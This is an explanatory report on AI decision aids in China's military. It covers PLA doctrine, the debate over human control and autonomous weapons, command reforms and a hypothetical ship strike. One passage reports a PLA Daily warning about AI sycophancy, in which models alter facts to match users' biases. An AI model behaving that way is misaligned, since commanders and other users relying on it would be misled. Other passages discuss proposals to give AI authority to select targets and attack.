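# AI decision support in the Chinese military and China's commitments to human control

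## Decision aids, human control and how the Chinese military is commanded

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that help officers decide what to do in war. They combine reports from satellites, drones, radars and other sources, and give a commander an analysis, a prediction or a recommended action. Many of the newer ones rely on artificial intelligence (AI). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is buying and testing them, while China's government maintains that weapons must stay under human control. That promise about weapons may not cover software that only gives advice, and an officer who approves the advice may not control the result.

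Other armed forces use similar tools. The United States has the Maven Smart System, Israel has Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine has Delta. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write in *China's Military AI Wish List* that these tools matter especially to the PLA, which hopes they will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. The researchers found PLA units asking for programs that scan world news for signs of unrest and programs that help officers choose targets.

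### What a decision aid does, and where an autonomous weapon begins

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, defines both decision aids and autonomous weapons. Its paper *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* describes decision aids as tools that display, combine or analyse information, or propose ways of reaching a goal. They do not "make" decisions, though they often influence them strongly. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The practical difference is what triggers the attack. A program that finds a target, identifies it and recommends a missile is still a decision aid as long as a person has to give the order.

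Diplomats have spent more than ten years trying to put that line into a text. They meet in a group of governmental experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a person only sets the target's parameters beforehand. So an officer who launches a missile to attack any ship of a certain class that it finds in a certain area is using an autonomous weapon, while an officer who orders an attack on one particular ship because software pointed it out is using a decision aid.

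Read literally, the draft also covers only systems that perform all three functions. It would not cover software that identifies and selects a target but waits for a person to order the attack.

The draft only ever had provisional agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts ended three years of work in September 2026 with a "significantly watered down" final report. In November the treaty's members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

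If China's commitments turn out not to cover decision aids, they will share that limit with American policy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these systems usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle that runs from observing a target to attacking it. A human is *in the loop* when the machine can select targets and use force only on a human command. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes this definition from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. A human is *on the loop* when the machine can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine does both without human input.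 *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), compares these terms with the Pentagon's, under which a weapon with a supervising operator still counts as autonomous.

The vocabulary of "loops" suits a decision aid less well than a machine that fires, because a headquarters has one loop for finding targets, another for checking them and a third for choosing the weapon. According to *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, "in the loop" is ambiguous until the speaker defines which loop. An officer may have sole authority over the choice of weapon but no part in finding or checking the targets.

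### Meaningful human control

Advocates of "meaningful human control" want to rule out that kind of empty presence. States have not agreed on a definition, but Brookings (2024) offers a usable one, in a glossary that American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. (The Chinese experts wrote glossaries of their own.) It has three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
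- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Human control of a decision aid depends on whether the officer understands what information the software used, how it tends to fail and why it produced a given answer, and has time to check that answer against something else. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns that machine learning can make it difficult or even impossible to understand why a system produced an answer. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC asks that users be able to supervise effectively and intervene in time, and the same request makes sense for software that gives advice.

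Human control also requires the power to refuse. An officer who must justify every refusal in writing, but no approvals, has little of that power, even with a "reject" button. Finally, a person must answer for the decision. According to the experts' draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

Automation bias can undermine human control that looks sound on paper. It is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question. The ICRC considers this tendency especially strong under pressure and says it can lead someone to launch an attack based solely on the software's output, becoming "a human rubber stamp".

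How much control the law requires is still disputed. The experts' draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the Pentagon to "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, Turkey's delegate said that such wording creates no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant, direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

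### An invented example: a strike on a ship

In a hypothetical case, a drone picks up a naval radar in a strait at 09:00. At 09:40 a satellite photographs a large ship 22 kilometres further east. Fusion software merges the two reports into one track because they seem to describe the same object. The match is plausible, since a ship making 20 knots covers about 25 kilometres in 40 minutes. A recognition model labels the track an enemy destroyer, with a score of 92 per cent. Planning software then ranks three ways to attack it: missiles from a coastal battery, missiles from aircraft, or a torpedo from a submarine. At 09:46 the commander approves the first option, and the battery's crew fires.

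The commander is in the loop. What people contributed at each step is another matter, and it could vary a great deal.

| Step | A person is well informed | A person is rushed | No person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An analyst opens the photograph and knows its age | An analyst glances at one symbol among hundreds | Software forwards everything above a set score |
| Fusion | An operator sees both reports and can separate them | An operator accepts the merged track to clear a queue | The merger happens automatically and leaves no visible trace |
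| Identification | An officer sees the evidence for the label, and the next most likely label | An officer sees a label and a score, with no time for another look | The label goes straight to the planning software |
| Ranking | Staff know the criteria and can add options | Staff read the top line | Engineers fixed the criteria months ago, and nobody on duty knows them |
| Approval | The commander has the photograph, the civilian traffic and the freedom to wait | The commander has two minutes and one recommendation | The software approves targets of this type by itself |

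A headquarters could match the right-hand column in the first four rows, and its software would still count as a decision aid with a human in the loop. The arrangement becomes an autonomous weapon only when approval is automatic, as in the last row.

Fusion is the step where a mistake would be hardest to notice. Suppose the ship in the photograph is a ferry, and the destroyer has switched off its radar and gone another way. The recognition model, which relies heavily on the radar signal, will still label the merged track a destroyer. Its 92 per cent measures only how well the track fits a destroyer's profile, so the commander cannot tell from it whether the two reports belonged together. The ICRC warns that when several systems feed one decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process. Small error rates also add up. If detection, fusion and identification were each right 95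 times in 100, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 86 times in 100.

The recognition model also has weaknesses. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* explains that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that gaps in sensor coverage or enemy deception often skew military data. A model trained on peacetime photographs could face both problems on the first day of a war, when captains start to disguise their ships.

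The ranking also affects the outcome. All three options are attacks, and if the software wasn't designed to propose a second satellite pass, the commander has to think of it unprompted while a ship is about to leave missile range.

### Who commands the PLA

The PLA answers to the Communist Party first. The Central Military Commission, a party and state body chaired by Xi Jinping, heads it. Below the Commission, five theatre commands (Eastern, Southern, Western, Northern and Central) direct operations in their regions, while the services, such as the navy and the air force, train and equip the theatres' forces. Military commanders share authority with political commissars, and party committees inside units make major decisions collectively. Reforms that began in 2015 produced this layout, and purges of senior officers have since disturbed it. In testimony to a US congressional commission,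 *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) observed that China's leaders insist on tight political control, particularly over strategic capabilities such as nuclear weapons. The ship example is therefore simplified in having a lone commander. In the PLA, a commander and a commissar might have to agree, and a strike that could start a war might go up to the Central Military Commission.

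Chinese official texts divide the PLA's modernisation into three stages. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) gives their Chinese names. Mechanisation (机械化) means modern ships, aircraft, vehicles and other equipment. Informatisation (信息化) means linking them through networks and using data to direct them. Intelligentisation (智能化) means adding AI and related technologies, above all to process the data and speed up decisions. In the ship example, the missile battery belongs to the first stage, the data link from the drone to the second, and the recognition model to the third. The stages overlap. In 2017 Xi called for the PLA to achieve basic mechanisation by 2020, and in 2020, according to Stokes, China set the goal of speeding up all three together by 2027. Intelligentisation is the least defined stage. The PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised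 warfare, according to Bresnick, who considers the vagueness deliberate. PLA doctrine still creates a clear demand for decision-support software, since it calls for finding and striking the weak points in an enemy's networks faster than human staffs can work.

### What outsiders can observe

China keeps its military AI programmes secret, and software is easy to hide. Analysts can count missile launchers in satellite images, but they cannot see which program a headquarters uses to rank targets. Stokes found in early 2024 that public information about specific AI systems in PLA service was still sparse. Outsiders have to infer the rest from several kinds of public sources, each with its own bias.

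- Doctrinal writing, in official texts and military books, describes what the PLA wants to be able to do. It is a poor guide to what units can do now.
- Changes in organisation and personnel indicate where authority has moved. The party seldom explains them in full.
- Requests for proposal are public notices in which a PLA unit describes a product it wants and invites bids. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 that relate to AI, from 2023 and 2024. The collection contains nothing classified, and many of the sums are small enough to suggest experiments. The researchers also declined to count requests by task, because some notices give too little detail and others combine several tasks. A notice proves that a unit wanted something, and leaves open whether anyone delivered it.
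- Published trials and technical articles come closer to working systems, though people tend to publish their successes. Bresnick, who read 130 Chinese journal articles, warns that even authors inside the PLA may not know of the latest work or may lack permission to discuss it. Some probably censor themselves.
- The military's newspaper answers to the party. Its articles are better evidence of what the leadership wants officers to hear than of what happens in a command post.
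- Diplomatic texts record what China has told other states. Drafters choose their words to keep options open, so a narrow definition can matter more than a broad promise.
- Experiments on people who use decision aids measure how readily they accept bad advice. No outside researcher can run one on a PLA commander in wartime, so the results apply to China only by analogy.

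## What Chinese doctrine asks of information and command

The PLA's interest in decision software follows from its theory of modern war, which holds that the side that controls information wins. Modern forces fight as connected systems, so the quickest way to beat one is to paralyse its connections. That takes precise strikes on the right points and a current picture of the battle that all the attacking units share. This picture holds more data than officers can read in time, so machines must sort it, predict the enemy's next move and propose a response.

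Chinese military writers broadly agree on the early steps but disagree on the last, because it raises the question of how much a commander may hand over. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, by Iida, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, surveys their articles, many of them from the military's newspaper. He found nobody who argued that AI would have only a minor effect on war.

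### From informatised to intelligentised warfare

Chinese strategists classify wars by what decides them. *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative 2013 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, identifies three elements of war: materials, energy and information. In mechanised wars, armies won by using materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informatised wars (信息化战争), information matters most. It lets the services fight together efficiently, and a cyberattack can paralyse an enemy's chain of command without physical destruction.

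The PLA drew much of this from watching other countries' wars. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes how the Gulf War and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo turned Chinese attention to theories of command. PLA researchers studied the American idea of linking all forces through networks, and noticed that an army that depends on networks can be attacked through them. The PLA then gave priority to cyber and electronic warfare.

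Official policy followed in 2015, when China's government made "informatized local wars" the basis of its military preparations in its defence white paper. In 2019 it wrote that war was evolving towards informatised warfare and that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University define intelligentised warfare (智能化战争) as war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods".

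Several events in between led up to the new term. According to Kania, a debate about the future of command began in the PLA after the computer program AlphaGo beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016. That year, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission called for AI, big data and cloud computing in the joint command system. The 2017 national AI plan then listed support for command decisions among AI's military uses.

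Chinese military writers disagree about whether intelligentised warfare is a new kind of war or an advanced form of informatised warfare. Li Minghai of the National Defense University thinks it is new. He argues that the way people produce goods determines the way they fight. Farming societies fought with spears and swords, industrial ones with tanks and aircraft, and information-age ones with networks. He expects war to change again once AI takes over the brain's work of calculation. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's infantry college, call intelligentised warfare the highest form of informatised warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position. He says wars will still be informatised, since AI is a kind of information technology, but AI could change them as much as nuclear weapons did.

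The choice of label matters because a headquarters can add software and keep its structure if AI only improves informatised warfare, but may have to abandon that structure if AI brings a new kind of war. Iida attributes the disagreement to different forecasts about AI. Writers who expect it to match or surpass human intelligence soon tend to predict a new kind of war, while those who expect it to remain an aid see continuity with informatised warfare.

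Chinese military textbooks adopted intelligentised warfare before the official strategic guideline did. Mayer (2025) writes in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* made it the dominant model of future conflict. In December 2024, Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, still wrote only that the PLA might change its guideline from winning informatised wars to winning intelligentised ones, in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*.

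Xi Jinping moved the official language a little further on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. In its English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the "network information system", the PLA's term for its command, communications and sensor networks, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xi's Chinese phrase for that system, 智能化军事体系, uses the same word as "intelligentised warfare", a link the English translation obscures. The phrase appears in the headline of *中国国防部：加快供给先进战斗力 逐步构建智能化军事体系*, a report by the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao on China's defence ministry repeating the goal a week later. The ministry's spokesperson described modernisation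 as a fusion of mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation, so the older stages are still part of it.

Xi's remarks are the most authoritative recent statement of the aim, but in Xinhua's account he did not specify which decisions the new system should support or whether it should make any itself. He did insist on the party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and on tighter supervision of major military projects.

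### Winning by paralysing a system

Chinese theorists use the term *information dominance* (制信息权) to mean, roughly, one side's ability to gather and use information while stopping the other side from doing so. They apply this idea to what they call a confrontation between systems. Such a system includes the radars and satellites that find targets, the networks that carry their reports, the headquarters where decisions are made and the weapons that fire.

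*System destruction warfare*, the PLA's theory of victory, holds that an attacker can win by stopping the enemy's ships and aircraft from working together, without having to destroy most of them. According to Kania, the PLA's leading theorists expect an enemy's command, communications and reconnaissance systems to be the primary targets. They favour a highly offensive approach that paralyses the enemy while keeping the PLA's own command systems running. They also think information attacks work best combined with firepower, so a campaign might pair jamming and cyberattacks with missiles.

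Suppose a fleet has six sensors, four missile ships and one relay ship that passes every sensor's reports to every missile ship. Any sensor can then guide any missile ship to a target, which gives the fleet 24 possible pairings. Sinking one missile ship removes six of them, while sinking the relay removes all 24, even if the relay carries no missiles. If the fleet has a second relay that can carry the full load, sinking the first removes none. To remove all 24, the attacker must hit both relays before the fleet can reroute its data or bring in a third.

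Finding the right target therefore requires knowing how the enemy's network is working at that moment. The evidence is scattered across intercepted signals, ship movements, satellite images and records of past exercises, and the answer can change within minutes. AI could help by sorting the evidence and estimating which nodes matter most.

*Multi-domain precision warfare* is the PLA's operational concept for this kind of attack. Forces use data and AI to find weak points in the enemy's system and strike them from several domains, such as sea, air, space and computer networks. In the toy example, a cyber unit might disable one relay while an aircraft fires at the other. Neither attack achieves much alone, so the two units need the same information and timetable. A mistaken recommendation could also do more damage than in an ordinary strike, because software would be choosing the target for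 its supposed role in a network. An officer can identify a destroyer from a photograph but cannot tell from it whether the ship is relaying data.

Some writers extend the theory to the enemy commander's mind. Li Yi, in the *People's Daily*, described a "cognitive space" in which the aim is to weaken commanders' ability to decide and their will to resist. Dong Jianmin, in *China National Defense Daily*, imagined analysing an enemy's decisions in real time and taking control of its command centre by computer. The same methods would work against the PLA. If Chinese commanders come to depend on decision software, it becomes one of the most valuable targets in their system, and an enemy might prefer feeding it false data to switching it off.

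### One picture for every headquarters

Paralysing a system quickly depends on shared battlefield awareness, meaning a common, current picture of the battle, fused from many sensors and available to all the units and headquarters that need it. Building that picture is mostly unglamorous engineering, and most of it has to work before AI can add much. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), also identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentisation.

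The engineering starts with common data formats. In the ship example, a drone and a satellite each reported a vessel. Software can compare the two reports only if they use the same coordinates, synchronised clocks and the same categories of ship. They also have to state how uncertain they are. Suppose two radars report ships 3 kilometres apart at the same moment. A simple test divides that distance by the combined uncertainty of the reports:

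distance ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical position errors of the two radars. If each radar is typically wrong by 1 kilometre, the result is about 2.1, and the reports could easily describe one ship. If each is typically wrong by 300 metres, the result is about 7, and there are almost certainly two ships. This test is impossible if the format carries positions but leaves out the errors.

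The reports then have to travel between services, and the target may keep moving in the meantime. A ship that can make 30 knots covers up to 37 kilometres in 40 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 4,300 square kilometres, which may contain dozens of other vessels. If the next report arrives after 5 minutes, the circle is only about 67 square kilometres, because its area grows with the square of the delay. A smaller circle contains fewer ships that software could confuse with the target. Fast data links therefore reduce the risk of mistaken identity as well as speeding up the attack.

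Fusion software can then merge reports of two different ships into one track, as in the earlier example, or count one observation twice. A drone's report might reach a theatre headquarters directly and again through a naval command post. Unless both copies are labelled with their origin, the software may treat them as independent confirmation and assign higher confidence to a track that is based on a single observation.

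Finally, different levels of command need different views of the same data. A missile battery needs the exact position of one ship, refreshed every few seconds, while a theatre headquarters needs less detail on hundreds of ships and aircraft. Both must use the same identifier for the same ship, and a correction at one level has to reach the other. If jamming cuts the link for ten minutes, their data will diverge, and the software needs a rule for which version to keep when the link returns.

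A common picture also affects who commands, because a general who can see what a battery commander sees can take over that commander's decisions. According to Kania, PLA doctrine combines centralised command at the strategic level with room for front-line commanders' "subjective initiative", and the theatre commands appear to be training for a balance between the two. The technology can support either approach, because it can give junior officers enough information to act alone or give their superiors enough to stop them.

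The PLA has been working on these problems for half a century. Kania dates its first "command automation" project to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot in the missile force. In 1978 the Central Military Commission decided to extend command automation across the armed forces. The early systems worked as demonstrations but were fragmented and could share little information between services. In the early 2000s the PLA put more emphasis on common standards. It then introduced an integrated command platform, designed for joint use from the start, and joint data links probably modelled on those of the United States and NATO. New satellites, including the Gaofen and Yaogan series, widened the area it can watch.

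That history helps explain the demand for fusion software. The PLA has added sensors and links for decades, and each addition produces more reports for someone to read.

### Why theorists want a "command brain"

Dong Jianmin makes the argument from information overload most directly. He writes that the human brain and senses cannot take in large volumes of battlefield information that changes from moment to moment, so decisions that depend on the commander alone will arrive too late to be useful. He concludes that the traditional chain of command, in which orders pass down level by level, will no longer be viable, and that commanders will need a support system that prompts them, without being asked, to make decisions based on the latest analysis.

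Software that alerts officers without being asked affects human control because it changes who decides which problems get attention. An officer who asks software a question has already chosen what to worry about, but one who receives an alert with a proposed response may spend the available time on that one problem, and the software's designers will have determined what triggers an alert.

Xu Chunlei and colleagues call the result a "command brain" (指挥大脑). In a January 2020 *PLA Daily* article, they described existing command systems, which collect, process and transmit information, as "external tools of the human brain". The command brain would instead be an "extension" of the human brain, involved in every stage of command, and people and machines would make decisions jointly. The metaphor leaves open what happens when people and machines disagree.

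Li Minghai is more specific about human-machine collaborative decision-making. He says people should make the high-level decisions that require a certain artistry, because they are creative and flexible, while machines should process the data, because they are fast, precise and don't get tired. He also gives a central place in command and control to a "cloud brain" that would connect widely dispersed units, gather their information and reorganise the network after a cyberattack.

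Doubts about the PLA's own officers strengthen the case for such software. Kania recounts that in 2015 military leaders, including Xi, began to complain of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. A decision aid could plausibly help with all five. But an officer who can't judge a situation is also poorly placed to notice when the software's assessment is wrong.

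For now the command brain is an aspiration. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a National Bureau of Asian Research study, Nouwens (2025) reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command and control as the next development after unmanned systems, though a distant one. In the meantime, simulated battles would train officers who have never fought a war and produce data for training the command brain. But software trained on simulations picks up the assumptions of the people who programmed them, so if those programmers misjudged how an American admiral would react, the command brain would repeat the error.

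In June 2026 the military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, also called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases, according to Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. If a command brain tends to agree with its commander, its agreement is weak evidence that the commander's judgement is sound.

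### How far the human may withdraw

One popular view is that humans should plan and machines should execute. Li Fenglei and colleagues, who work for a state-owned missile manufacturer, described something close to this view in 2018. In what they call "machine-led warfare", people move from the front line to the rear, where they decide strategy and command the campaign, while unmanned systems move forward and carry out the tactics.

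The formula that humans plan and machines execute suits robots better than decision aids. When a headquarters uses planning software, the software does part of the planning, so the plan is no longer purely human.

In an April 2019 *PLA Daily* article, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science distinguished three levels of command and gave AI a smaller role at each higher level.

| Level | Role for AI | Role for people |
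|---|---|---|
| Tactical: single engagements | Command authority in fast actions such as air defence, missile defence and network defence | Direct command where political sensitivity is high, the objective is special or the environment is complex |
| Campaign: a series of operations | Part of the authority over planning, assigning tasks, choosing targets and allocating resources | The rest of that authority |
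| Strategic: the war as a whole | An auxiliary role | Decisions on personnel, on when to start and end combat, and on weapons that can cause mass casualties |

The first row goes beyond decision support. Yuan and colleagues included selecting targets and authorizing attacks among the tactical decisions that militaries were increasingly handing to AI because humans react too slowly. A system with that authority would be an autonomous weapon under the definitions that diplomats have been discussing. The examples Yuan and colleagues gave are defensive, and several navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Still, researchers at the PLA's leading academy were arguing in the PLA's newspaper that some systems should attack without human approval.

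Their exceptions could be very wide. An attack on an enemy destroyer in a strait would probably be politically sensitive and take place in a complex environment, so a person would command it directly. But the second row would also apply. Software might already have chosen the ship from a list of possible targets, assigned the missile battery and scheduled the strike. A person would then order the execution of a plan made partly by a machine, which is nearly the reverse of Li Fenglei's formula.

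Other writers expect either more or less of AI than Yuan does. Li Minghai expects that, if neural networks advance far enough, AI could make even strategic decisions "entirely without human involvement", in Iida's paraphrase. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces holds that people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" because machines cannot match human creativity or flexibility.

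The main question is why people should keep a decision at all. Wang's argument depends on what machines can't do, so it weakens as they gain those abilities. Li Minghai accepts the same premise but expects machines to improve. Yuan and colleagues argue that people must keep the final say over strategy even if AI improves rapidly. Of the three positions, only this one protects human authority as software improves, and it does so only at the highest level.

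A second disagreement concerns speed. Yuan and Dong suggest that the greatest danger is reacting too late, which waiting for human approval would make more likely. Wang's argument implies that the greatest danger is misjudging an unfamiliar situation, which may justify the delay. A military could reasonably adopt the first view for missile defence and the second for the opening attack of a war, but the theorists rarely specify which tasks belong in each group.

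Major General Zhu Xiaoqian heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, which specialises in communications technology and the command of ground forces. In August 2026 he argued in *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal, that the PLA should collect and analyse vast amounts of combat data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. He wrote that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decision-making in real time. He also wrote that the PLA must use AI to get ahead of an opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. Bloomberg reported the article, and Сизов (2026) provides a Ukrainian version of that report in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*.

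Taken literally, Zhu assigns machines the planning and some of the decisions, which would go further than Yuan's division of authority at the campaign level. But "automate decision-making" could mean anything from choosing which radar should track which aircraft to launching missiles without approval. The phrase has also been translated from Chinese into English and then into Ukrainian, so its exact wording cannot show which meaning Zhu intended.

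A second article in the same leading journal was more cautious. Scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's report. Under their proposal, algorithms and big data help commanders process information and develop plans. That describes a decision aid, which Zhu's version may not. The two articles therefore describe noticeably different roles for the commander.

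Both articles are hard to reconcile with the *PLA Daily*'s recurring promise that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests the newspaper may no longer be able to keep that promise. Kania offers a possible explanation. She writes that the PLA's discussion has been more pragmatic than debates in the American and other NATO militaries. PLA writers have looked for the combination of people and machines that would work best in battle, and have been less inclined to treat traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement. If she is right, most of them would change their minds about the human role on evidence of performance, and the promise depends on what they currently think machines do badly.

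Party politics could discourage automation or add to the pressure for it. A leadership that insists on absolute control has reason to distrust software that acts without orders. But it may also distrust its generals, and Nouwens suggests that if corruption continues in the senior ranks, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get around potentially disloyal officers. A system that helps Beijing supervise or bypass a theatre commander would strengthen human control at the top while weakening it in the field.

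### What doctrinal writing is good evidence for

These texts carry different weight. A defence white paper or a speech by Xi commits the leadership to a general aim. A textbook influences what officers learn. An article by a serving general in a leading journal shows that the PLA permits the argument, but not that it has adopted it. A writer's employer also matters. Li Fenglei, who predicted machine-led warfare, worked for a company that had an interest in selling the machines.

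When Iida surveyed the debate, PLA writers were using at least three terms for decisions that people and AI make together, which he took as a sign that they had reached no consensus. Military bureaucracies need standard terms before they can write regulations, so consistent use of one term in official documents would be a better sign of a decision than another enthusiastic article.

The rules that officers must follow are much harder to see. The PLA has had a trial outline for joint operations since about the start of 2021, and Kania cites a *PLA Daily* review of its first year, but the outline's full text is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot compare Yuan's three levels with any order on when a battery commander may let software choose a target. Nor can they tell whether an academic's proposal to transfer authority is years ahead of the regulations or slightly behind them.

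Doctrine also does not show which software military units have. Nouwens suggests watching civilian decision-making software in China as a stand-in. That would help show what Chinese engineers can build, but it could make military progress look greater than it is, because civilian systems usually have plenty of real data and no enemy trying to corrupt it.

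## How the command structure was reorganised, and who now decides

The PLA's rules for joint operations are secret, but the outline of its headquarters structure is public and is a fair guide to where decision aids will be used. Software that merges reports from ships, aircraft and missile units belongs in a headquarters that commands all three, and it serves whoever has the authority to act on the result. Since late 2015 Xi has taken command of operations away from the individual services and given it to joint headquarters under the Central Military Commission. Since 2023 he has also removed many of the senior officers who ran those headquarters.

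### From the services to joint headquarters

Before the reform, orders passed through the services and four General Departments in Beijing. They now go straight from the Commission to the theatre commands, as Czin and Matthias explain in *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, an essay collection from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Commission had grown to 11 members in 2004, when the heads of the services joined it. Xi cut it to seven in 2016, leaving out the service chiefs but including the chief of the new Joint Staff Department.

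A theatre commander directs forces from several services, so the theatre's joint operations command centre is the natural place to merge their reports and a likely place to run the fusion and planning software in the ship example. But the services still equip those forces, and each may have chosen its own data formats. The reform gave theatre commanders a reason to demand a common picture, which engineers then had to build.

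At the national level, the Joint Staff Department is responsible for combat planning, joint operations and training (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026, *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*). The Commission also has a Joint Operations Command Center. Staff there would probably use decision-support software for different decisions than a theatre command would. A theatre might use it to rank three ways of attacking a ship, while Beijing might use it to decide whether the Eastern or Northern Theatre Command should get aircraft that both have requested. A bad recommendation in Beijing would affect more forces, and the staff checking it would be further from the original sensor reports.

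In a theatre, the software would serve both the commander and the political commissar, who typically hold the same grade and rank. The commander has spent a career on warfighting and training, and the commissar on loyalty and party work. Even if both must approve a strike, only the commander has much training in judging whether a radar track is plausible.

### The break-up of the Strategic Support Force

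The first round of reform also created the Strategic Support Force, which brought together units for space, cyber and electronic warfare. In April 2024 Xi dissolved it and created three smaller forces. Broadly, the Aerospace Force runs satellites, the Cyberspace Force attacks and defends computer networks, and the Information Support Force builds and runs the PLA's own networks.

The Information Support Force matters most for decision aids, although it doesn't choose targets. The people who run a network influence which headquarters receives which data, and whose messages go first when jamming reduces capacity. If they prioritise the satellite feed over the drone's, the fusion software in a theatre centre will produce a different picture, and the officers looking at it may be unable to tell what is missing.

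The new force did some of its early work at an exercise in Tanzania in the summer of 2024. According to Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, one of its regiments helped set up the networks that connected command posts there to the headquarters of the Central Theatre Command. Tirk thinks the connection probably reached the Central Military Commission as well. The PLA had sent only about a battalion, so if he is right, Beijing can already follow a unit of a few hundred soldiers on another continent. The exercise is little evidence of how well such a link would survive enemy jamming.

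Tirk writes that the theatres can apparently direct cyber and electronic warfare units, provided that the effects stay inside the theatre. Applying that limit requires predicting how far the effects will spread. Jamming one ship's radar is a local act, but malicious code that disables a relay might spread to computers on the other side of the world. If software makes the prediction, it helps determine whether the theatre or Beijing decides.

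### The Chairman Responsibility System

Above the theatres, the Chairman Responsibility System gives the final say to the Commission's chairman personally. Kareem Korayem, an independent researcher, writes in *Why Xi’s Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA’s Effectiveness* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the system routes all major military decisions through Xi and concentrates even tactical authority in one person.

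Xi may not use all of that authority. In the version of *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, Saunders argues that Xi has in practice continued to respect many of the PLA's institutional interests, although the latest purges challenge that pattern. This is compatible with Korayem's account, which describes what Xi is entitled to do rather than what he has tended to do. But Xi's habit of leaving matters to trusted generals is a weaker guide to his future behaviour now that most of those generals have gone.

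The leadership still insists on the system. On 9 November 2026, Zhang Shengmin, the Commission's only remaining vice-chairman, told the armed forces to implement it and obey Xi's command, according to World Journal's *中共軍委副主席張升民要求全軍：堅決聽從習近平指揮* (2026).

No public text lists the decisions that count as major. A strike on a foreign warship would almost certainly qualify, at least at the start of a war. But a large missile campaign might involve hundreds of targets on its first day, and if Xi spent five minutes on each, he could consider only 12 an hour. He would have to delegate, approve whole categories of target in advance, or approve long lists. If he signed a list of 200 targets that software had compiled and his staff had checked in a hurry, he would have made the decision, as the system requires, but probably without examining most of the targets.

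### Closer direction or more independence

A shared picture could help Beijing direct a missile battery closely, or help the battery's commander act alone. In the ship example, the difference between the two grows as the connection to theatre headquarters worsens.

| Link to headquarters | If software mainly serves the top | If software mainly serves the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Headquarters picks the ship and the moment to fire | The battery commander picks both, and headquarters can object |
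| Slow | The request waits for approval while the ship moves | The commander fires within limits agreed beforehand and reports afterwards |
| Cut | The battery holds its fire | The commander decides from local sensors and the last shared picture |

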